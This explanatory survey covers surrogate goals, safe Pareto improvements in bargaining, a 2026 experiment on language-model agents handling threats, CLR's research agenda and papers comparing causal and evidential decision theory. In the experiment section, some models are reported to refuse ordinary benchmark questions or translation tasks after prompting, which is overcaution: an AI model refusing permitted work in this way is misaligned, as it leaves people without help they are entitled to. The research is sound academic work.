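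Even if Alice has no doubts, she has no reason to prefer one threat to the other when carrying out either would be equally bad for her. One remedy is to make the agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice carelessly overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent will resist her more than Bob would have wanted. In CLR's 2026 research plan, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni prefers to make the surrogate threat slightly less bad for the threatener to carry out. The agent can do this without changing its values, by adopting a policy of conceding as often to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

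Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would leave Alice worse off and give her a reason to resist it. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much her threats were worth. With a surrogate goal, he doesn't need to know how strong her position is, because the agent bargains as it would have without one.

### Where the idea came from

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the center. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, the first published account of the idea. He later wrote about the difficulties of implementing surrogate goals and how they work when the parties are uncertain or have private information. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in "Separation from hyperexistential risk", an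 article about keeping AI systems away from outcomes worse than extinction.

The way surrogate goals work suggests that they are not an offshoot of FDT, despite Yudkowsky's article and the shared interest in blackmail. Bob gives his agent the goal before Alice decides what to threaten, and her knowledge of it causes her to choose a different threat. A causal decision theorist can therefore adopt a surrogate goal for ordinary causal reasons, and Alice can follow CDT as well. Neither needs to suppose that an algorithm had a different output. The dates don't settle the question, because Oesterheld's proposal came before the FDT paper but well after TDT and UDT, which he knew.

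FDT and surrogate goals also differ on how an agent should respond to threats. FDT's supporters want an agent to refuse threats so that reliable predictors won't make them, while an agent with a surrogate goal may give in as often as she did before adopting it.

The works that developed the idea draw mainly on game theory. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and Daniel Ellsberg's 1968 paper on blackmail, but neither FDT paper. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) builds on economists' work on delegation, which is mostly about how a principal should instruct a representative who has interests of her own. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that representatives are loyal, and study what else a principal can gain by changing their instructions.

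They also use the theory of program equilibrium, which studies games between computer programs that can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to another program. The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984.

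MIRI contributed to this literature. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé 2024) cites a 2014 workshop paper by Yudkowsky and five others on cooperation between programs, but it does not cite FDT. So the two institutes share an interest in agents that can inspect each other's code, but there is little sign that surrogate goals came from MIRI's decision theories.

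### The Demand Game

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Surrogate goals are a special case. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country can raise an army or send only its leader, and can either demand the desert or refrain. In the table, Aliceland chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

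| | Demand with army | Refrain with army | Demand with leader | Refrain with leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand with leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain with leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, which they trust but cannot predict, even with probabilities. They therefore can't tell whether a compromise, such as dividing the desert, would be better for them than letting the commissions decide.

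They can still improve their prospects by changing the commissions' instructions. Each parliament forbids its commission to raise an army and tells it to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war, worth −3 to each side. The commissions now face this game:

| | Demand with leader | Refrain with leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand with leader** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain with leader** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

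To the commissions, this game has the same payoffs as the part of the original game in which both countries have armies, so they should do the equivalent of whatever they would have done there. If they would have gone to war, their leaders now clash harmlessly and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other result is worth the same as before.

To state this generally, let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ, and let **u** give the payoffs by the original players' own values. A game Γˢ, made from Γ by restricting the options and perhaps changing the payoffs that the representatives act on, is an SPI on Γ if

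**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty

The inequality must hold for every player. The SPI is strict if there is also some chance that at least one player does better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another option no matter what the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play any two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names.

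The parliaments don't need to calculate any probabilities, but doing so shows what they might gain. In the original game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out 1/16 of the time and each country gets 0.75 on average. Replacing war with a clash of leaders improves that outcome by 4 for each country, which raises the average to 0.75 + 1/16 × 4 = 1.

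The assumption that the commissions play both games alike is less plausible for humans than for programs. Human negotiators would know that a clash between leaders kills nobody, so they might demand more. The parliaments could address this by tying the commissioners' pay to the payoffs in the second table, so that a clash would cost them as much as a war would.

Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would lose the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can use such conditional instructions to achieve an SPI in a program equilibrium. The proof requires that each player's payoff under the default instructions is at least as high as the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

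Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions, as Bob does when he gives his agent a surrogate goal. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner forbids it to steal and tells it to choose between projects using the payoffs it would have received if it stole while Robot 2 guarded the resource. Robot 2 can then stop guarding the resource. The robots choose their projects as before but without the slowdown, so both owners do better.

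Later work applies the idea beyond delegation. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone choosing which game others will play, and shows that one game is sometimes certain to turn out better than another even when nobody knows how either will be played. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs that rely on commitments others can check afterwards.

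### When each side would agree

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off as they would otherwise have been, but a party may still refuse it for fear of weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for conditions under which each party would accept one. Unlike the parliaments, their players have beliefs about what the others will do and maximise expected utility.

In their example, two people have AI assistants that negotiate the time of a meeting. If both assistants choose slot 1, the first person gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing. This can happen if both people insist on their favourite slot because each thinks the other will probably yield.

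DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the assistants run "renegotiation programs", which work as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, accept the original outcome.

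If both programs would replace a failed negotiation with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of nothing. If the programs fail to agree on an improvement, a player gets what she would have gotten anyway, and if they do agree, she gets at least as much. Using such a program can therefore hurt her only if others treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen. To conclude that she will renegotiate, they also assume that she prefers to do so when she expects the same payoff either way.

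The players might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome in the overlap is better for everyone.

They prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a certain minimum. A player's minimum is her payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for her. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example, only slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so each person is sure of at least 1.

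This guarantee should not make anyone bargain harder. The second person gets 1 if she accepts slot 1. If the first person's fallback offer gives her no more than that, she gains nothing by rejecting slot 1 in hope of the fallback. A more generous fallback could give her a reason to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be improved in general, because players with conflicting interests can always have beliefs that keep them from doing better than the minimum.

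The guarantee rules out the worst failures but leaves much of the original dispute unresolved. It also depends on idealised conditions, in which the players choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni says the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback even to opponents who renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would apparently fix this, but CLR has not yet confirmed it formally.

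### Will the parties demand more?

Once Bob's agent has a surrogate goal, Bob no longer loses anything when it refuses, so he would like it to refuse every time. Alice would then lose $100 whenever she carried out a threat to burn money. If she expects Bob to change the agent to always refuse, she has no reason to accept the arrangement. Insurers face the same problem when people take more risks because they are insured.

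If conflict becomes less damaging, aggressive negotiators will tend to do better, and principals may start to favour them without thinking about why.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure Alice. "Participation independence" requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not the other party takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other party would not take part. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% of some resource from everyone because it expects most of them to use an SPI, but would otherwise have demanded 50%.

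The simple argument for participation independence is that it leaves the other party in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused the SPI. The case for foreknowledge independence is less clear, but some researchers consider it important. It would also make timing matter. An agent who adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand still has something to lose if others carry out their threats, and so has a reason to limit its demands. If a principal sets the demands knowing that the surrogate will absorb the harm, nobody involved has that reason.

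The objection is serious because these conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is hard for an outsider to check. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might help. If a principal delegates fully to an agent with such a goal, the other side may need to verify only the agent's goals.

Oesterheld has raised a different worry, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. The parliaments' new instructions are certain to be at least as good as telling the commissions to play the original game, but this does not show that they are better than every other instruction the parliaments might give. A country that no longer trusts its default instructions has no obvious reason to choose the SPI based on them. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly avoid this problem because renegotiation can improve on any original program, so they do not need to single out one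 default.

### Which improvement?

A game often has many SPIs, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. If the parties can't agree on an SPI, they can fall back on what they would have done without one, but then they lose the improvement it would have brought.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which only one side gains. It is a version of the game Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. The players first commit to what each result of a symbolic "token" game will lead to, including payments between them. They then play the token game, perhaps by writing their moves on paper.

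| Moves (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 1's new payoff is always 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, so the game keeps its strategic structure. Player 2's payoffs stay the same, so she has no reason to object to the arrangement but also little reason to help set it up.

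Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, to find out how often SPIs exist. Token games with payments produced SPIs far more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments usually made it harder to agree on an SPI, because the players could use them to shift gains between them. Changing the representatives' payoffs, as in the Demand Game, tended to leave an easier choice among SPIs. Random games may not closely resemble real disputes, so the results are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any of them would work.

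Players can also gain by selling a stake in the outcome to an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the players' payoffs total 6 unless both dare, in which case they total −18. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will carry out a better outcome instead, pay the outsider the 24 saved and split the rest so that each still gets −9. If each player dares 1/6 of the time, the outsider's contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The players sell it in advance and share the proceeds, which leaves their incentives in the token game unchanged. The outsider must be willing to estimate how they will play, but the players don't have to agree on an estimate.

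### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make agents based on language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a directory listing, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money.

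They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples in which its answers to surrogate threats matched its answers to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a second prompt had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third, which did not mention surrogate goals, asked for a response to the rewritten version.
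- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This worked in the same way, except that they had fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

They first had to adjust the prompts because some models never gave in to threats. These models already treated surrogate and ordinary threats alike, so they could not provide a useful test. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

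For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses and estimated how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the squared difference between how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate one. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the two rates, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

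A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does. An agent that truly hated burning money might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in the model's choices when there was no threat |
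|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method did best here because a model that finds no surrogate threat answers the original question as usual. It also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

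The models, which also included GPT-3.5, were old by 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. When they tried the three-step method on the same model, it refused to translate so many threats that they got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiment also tests only half of what a surrogate goal needs. It shows that a simple procedure can make an agent's concessions to the two kinds of threat match fairly well when the agent can only give in or refuse. But no threatener had to decide whether to trust the agent and switch to the harmless threat. In real disputes, the target might respond in other ways, such as paying for favourable advertisements, and it is not obvious what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

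### CLR's research agenda

The 2026 agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote with input from several other researchers, is mostly about keeping SPIs available to future AI systems. DiGiovanni thinks advanced systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help. The concern is that people or earlier systems might make commitments that rule out SPIs. For example, two systems that can't yet verify each other's actions might each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource.

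As part of the agenda, CLR plans to look for cases in which current models recommend hasty commitments, misunderstand what an SPI is, or fail to consider one when it would clearly help. It also wants to see whether giving them good material on the subject improves their answers. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a follow-up guide, describes how to begin. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

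Another part is theoretical. CLR wants to know whether its results hold when one party commits first, and which early decisions could make an SPI unattractive or impossible. For instance, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. CLR intends to present easily adopted precautions of this kind to AI companies.

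The remaining part prepares for AI systems to do more of the research. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. CLR is therefore developing a benchmark to show which tasks it can safely give them. CLR would leave some questions for later, including how an AI system's attitudes to decision theory, which do not correct themselves, might affect its willingness to use SPIs.

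The agenda also covers arrangements without surrogate goals. For example, two systems might agree that if negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a possible historical precedent, though DiGiovanni notes that such precedents differ from SPIs in important ways.

### Would an FDT agent need a surrogate goal?

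An FDT agent that deters threats by refusing them might have no use for a surrogate goal. In a discussion of CLR's agenda, one commenter argued that intelligent agents who followed FDT or a related theory would solve the problem of fair bargaining without any special arrangement. The commenter said they could adopt a policy that makes a fair split the best offer for other agents to make, without every unfair offer leading to disaster.

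Such a policy can allow the agent to give in sometimes. In the example of Alice and Bob, suppose the agent gives in 24% of the time. A threat is then worth 0.24 × $300 − 0.76 × $100 = −$4 to Alice, so if she knows the policy, she will not make one.

DiGiovanni replied that Alice may have committed herself before she knew the agent's policy. Suppose she expected the agent to give in 60% of the time and committed to carrying out her threat if it refused. She would be making a mistake, but the agent's policy can't undo her commitment. If the agent refuses, she runs the advertisements and Bob loses $1,000. If she had threatened to burn money instead, he would have lost nothing.

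A supporter of FDT can answer that a sufficiently good predictor would have foreseen the policy. But as in Schwarz's Blackmail case, FDT recommends refusing to give in only if prediction mistakes are rare enough. DiGiovanni also thinks it is debatable whether FDT, as usually defined, implies never giving in. CLR mainly worries about parties that bind themselves before they can verify each other's plans, and the agenda treats a decision to follow UDT from now on as such a commitment.

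Alice could avoid the problem by promising to withdraw her threat if she turns out to have misjudged the agent. But she may fear that others would exploit the promise by being stubborn, and so prefer a threat she can't withdraw.

An agent with a surrogate goal can also refuse threats to burn money as firmly as any others. If burning the money is slightly cheaper for Alice than advertising, Alice has a reason to choose the harmless threat even if she is wrong about whether it will work. A surrogate goal would add nothing if threateners always predicted the agent correctly, so its value to someone who follows FDT depends on how often they mispredict her.

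## Decision theory from CLR's circle in academic journals

Surrogate goals work for followers of both CDT and EDT, but researchers who have worked at or with CLR have also asked which of the two theories is right. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted philosophers to consider FDT as a third option, while these researchers mostly argued about CDT and EDT. Two of their papers appeared in philosophy journals in 2021.

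### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A causal decision theorist who leaves Newcomb's problem with only $1,000 has lost nothing and can say that she made the best of a bad situation. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case without this excuse, in which a causal decision theorist chooses to lose money even though she could walk away with no loss. Conitzer was Oesterheld's doctoral supervisor.

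In their case, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

| The seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He will buy box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He will buy box 2 | $3 | Empty |
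| He will buy neither | $3 | $3 |

Whatever she predicted, at least one box contains money. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities, before he decides, for the three predictions in the table. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, and he buys a box.

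But the seller is right 75% of the time, so the box the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time. The buyer loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential decision theorist expects this loss from either box and buys neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that Levinstein and Soares's theory gives the same advice. Once he has paid, even the causal decision theorist agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, because his own purchase is evidence of it.

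The seller only needs to predict correctly more than 50% of the time, if she chooses the amount well. If she is right 60% of the time, for example, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.10 but loses $0.12 on average. Most people are predictable enough for the seller to beat 50%. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

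This also weakens a common reason for ignoring Newcomb's problem, that nobody will ever face it. Hardly anyone has a motive to give a million dollars to people who leave a thousand behind, but a seller who knows a predictable follower of CDT has an obvious motive to make them this offer.

A causal decision theorist could still object that the loss is only expected, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a second stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he judges that purchase as he would judge anybody else's. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. Philosophers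 call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

### How causal decision theorists can reply

One reply is that the buyer should make himself unpredictable. If he tosses a coin and the seller can't predict the result, his box contains money at least half the time and he makes a profit. But, as in Death in Damascus, CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. And some agents can't be unpredictable, such as a computer program that uses no randomness, because a seller who has its code can run it and see what it will do.

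Schwarz, the referee of the FDT paper, gives a more careful version of this reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer make the buyer evaluate the boxes by the beliefs he had before deliberating. On the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the buyer should choose an option only if it looks best at the moment of choice, and here none does. As the buyer settles on box 1, he becomes confident that the money is in box 2, and vice versa. If he settles on buying neither, he becomes confident that both boxes are full. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than a follower of EDT, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

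If she can foresee it, Schwarz's theory has no stable answer. He suggests that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, or that rationality may not settle the choice. Someone who knows he is inclined to buy a box "stupidly" on Tuesday would then be sensible to pay $0.20 on Monday. This answers the charge that CDT recommends every step towards a certain loss. But it doesn't help the program whose code the seller has read, because the program still has to do something on Tuesday.

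Other causal decision theorists accept that rational choices can add up to a loss. Gallow defends this view in *Escaping the Cycle* using a different case, which Schwarz presents with these numbers. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box you will end up with and put nothing in it, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose you have taken A. If the predictor expected you to keep it, A is worth $0 and B is worth $100. If she expected you to swap, A is worth −$100 and B is worth $0. B is worth $100 more either way, so a causal decision theorist pays $60 for it. If the predictor is never wrong, the causal decision theorist always loses $60, while someone who keeps the first box breaks even.

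Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually rational acts ruin a shared resource. In the same way, a series of his own rational choices may ruin an agent who can't bind himself. Schwarz, who also defends CDT, objects that people who all care only about the total good cannot produce such a tragedy, and that the agent's earlier and later selves all care about the same final sum. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives people who follow CDT worse boxes than people who follow EDT.

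CDT and EDT both sometimes lead an agent to reject a plan she endorsed earlier, a failing called dynamic inconsistency. CDT does this in Newcomb's problem, and EDT does it in the transparent version. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider these reversals easier to defend than the one in their own case. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses her influence over the prediction before she chooses, and in the transparent version she learns what is in the box. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, where the buyer changes his mind only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

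*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind these charges, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive conditions is dynamically inconsistent. If so, the problem is not unique to causal decision theory, and the Monday offer is weaker evidence for any particular rival. The original offer involves only one decision, so this reply does not address its expected loss of $0.25.

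A causal decision theorist could instead change the theory so that agents carry out the plan they would have committed to earlier, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. On Monday, planning to refuse both offers is certain to leave the buyer $0.20 better off than planning to pay to cancel, so he never pays to cancel. But because the seller has already made her prediction, the buyer still plans to buy a box and still loses $0.25 on average.

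As with Gauthier's theory, it is also unclear when the plan begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the plan begins with her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a version in which the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs, makes Monday's decision. They do not see how policy-CDT should treat a plan divided between two people.

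The most promising repair keeps two-boxing but drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He might consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Under one set, box 1 is probably empty, and under another, box 2 is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more under every set. The drawback is that he sometimes turns down both bets in a complementary pair, even though at least one would look good under any single set of probabilities.

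Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that their case is "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The qualifier "orthodox" is needed because Schwarz's theory and the version with several sets of probabilities are both causal theories that avoid the certain loss. The argument is strongest against CDT as a rule for predictable machines, because a defender of CDT cannot reply that such machines are unpredictable.

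People outside CLR had similar ideas. Stuart Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario on Less Wrong, and Demski had written there about similar bets against CDT. The philosophers Jack Spencer and Arif Ahmed made related arguments.

### Betting on the theory with more at stake

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They do not try to show that CDT is false. MacAskill devised the central argument and Vallinder led the writing. Their co-authors Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein had each discovered the same argument independently.

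Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The evidential calculation gives an average of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives saved for taking only box B and 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 for taking both, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. The causal calculation favors two-boxing by one life.

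If you are 99% confident in CDT and 1% in EDT, and you weigh the two theories accordingly, two-boxing scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and one-boxing scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so you take both boxes. But a large universe, or even a long human future, probably contains many people who reason somewhat as you do and face similar choices. Under EDT, your one-boxing is evidence that they will save more lives too, while under CDT they make no difference because you can't affect them.

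If your choice makes each of these people one percentage point more likely to one-box, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential side. With 1,025 of them, the evidential stakes reach about 99 lives, and 1% of 99 equals the causal side's 0.99. If there are more correlated people than that, one-boxing is the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

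Like ECL, the argument relies on distant people whose choices resemble yours, but they don't need to have values different from yours or give you anything in return. You only have to care about the people they save, so the argument wouldn't apply to someone who wanted the cure only for herself.

Comparing stakes across theories is often difficult. For example, it is unclear how to compare saving a life, under a theory on which only consequences matter, with breaking a promise, under a theory that forbids it. MacAskill and colleagues think EDT and CDT are easier to compare because they differ only in which probabilities they use, so an agent can assign the same value to a saved life under both.

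They also give a case in which this method favours CDT, to show that the comparison is not rigged. You can win $10,000 or $20,000 for a good charity in a Newcomb problem, and your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money. He gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Considered alone, the stakes of your choice are $9,600 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT. Your twin's matching choice reduces the stakes under EDT by $4,800 but leaves those under CDT unchanged. With vast numbers of correlated people, however, it would be a strange coincidence if their effects cancelled so neatly.

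The argument also relies on ECL's assumption that more people choose as you do than choose the opposite. If more people chose the opposite, even someone certain of EDT should take both boxes.

The main objection is that you shouldn't hedge between theories of rationality at all. A critic can say that you should follow the correct theory, or the one you find most likely, and that a 1% suspicion of error should not determine what you do. MacAskill and colleagues answer with two examples. If box B may contain a million doses of the cure and box A contains only a stick of gum, nearly everyone thinks you should take box B alone, and this is easiest to explain if people give some weight to EDT. It also seems reckless not to pay $5 for a book that would tell you which theory is correct before you choose, yet under either theory alone the book is a waste of money, because each already recommends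 a choice.

These examples support giving some weight to doubt, but they do not determine how much. To weigh one theory against another, you need a theory of how to weigh them, and you could be uncertain about that theory too. This leads to an infinite regress, which MacAskill and colleagues call a major challenge and do not claim to solve. They argue only that if you should hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

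The objection is stronger if the universe is infinite. On the method that compares ever larger regions, the evidential stakes grow without limit while the causal stakes remain at one life, so any confidence in EDT above zero decides the matter. A reader who accepts hedging when their confidence in EDT is 10% may reasonably reject it when their confidence is one in a trillion. The method also conflicts with a plausible principle about welfare, because its verdicts can depend on where people are as well as on how well their lives go.

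MacAskill and colleagues point out that the wager works for any theory that takes correlations between agents into account and sometimes recommends a different act from CDT, and they name FDT as one. So MacAskill, whose Bomb case is among the best-known objections to FDT, also helped to argue that altruists who are unsure whether CDT or FDT is correct have a reason to follow FDT.

### An agent who may be inside the prediction

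A third line of work concerns whether someone could keep CDT and still get the results that one-boxers want. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a perfect simulation of you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are real. A causal decision theorist who gives each possibility a 50% probability values one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. This calculation requires the simulation to care about the real person's money, an assumption that Dai had questioned in the case of Bomb.

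In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this idea extends. They hope CDT can reach the "ex ante optimal" policy, meaning the one with the highest expected value before the problem begins, counting everything the agent's policy is evidence for.

An imperfect predictor is not an obstacle in itself. Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin to choose her method. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. If it lands tails, she simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. You exist once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and philosophers disagree about how likely you should think it is that you are the simulation. The two leading views give answers of 1/4 and 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff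 on both, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

Other people's choices can depend on yours in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe this with a "dependence function", which gives the probability that another agent cooperates if you cooperate with probability *p*. In one example, the function for a woman named Dorothea and her indecisive twin is 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can think of her twin as running three simulations of her and then, with probability 5/6, doing what most of them do, and otherwise doing the opposite. Her twin chooses twice, which makes six simulations, so Dorothea gives only a 1/7 probability to being the real one.

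Not every dependence function has an exact translation of this kind. Suppose another agent cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p). She always cooperates if you decide by tossing a fair coin, and never does if you are certain to cooperate or certain to defect. If she relied on a fixed number of simulations, she would have to defect whenever they all defected, because she always defects when you are certain to defect. But simulations of someone tossing a coin will sometimes all defect by chance, so she could not always cooperate with a coin-tosser.

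Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. If the function has no sudden jumps, the agent can approximate the real dependence as closely as she likes by imagining more simulations. If it also has a slope everywhere, she needs to model only the effect of slightly changing her probabilities. She can also drop the simulations and directly assign herself some probability of being each thing that depends on her. They prove that with suitable beliefs of this kind, CDT always permits the policy that was best in advance.

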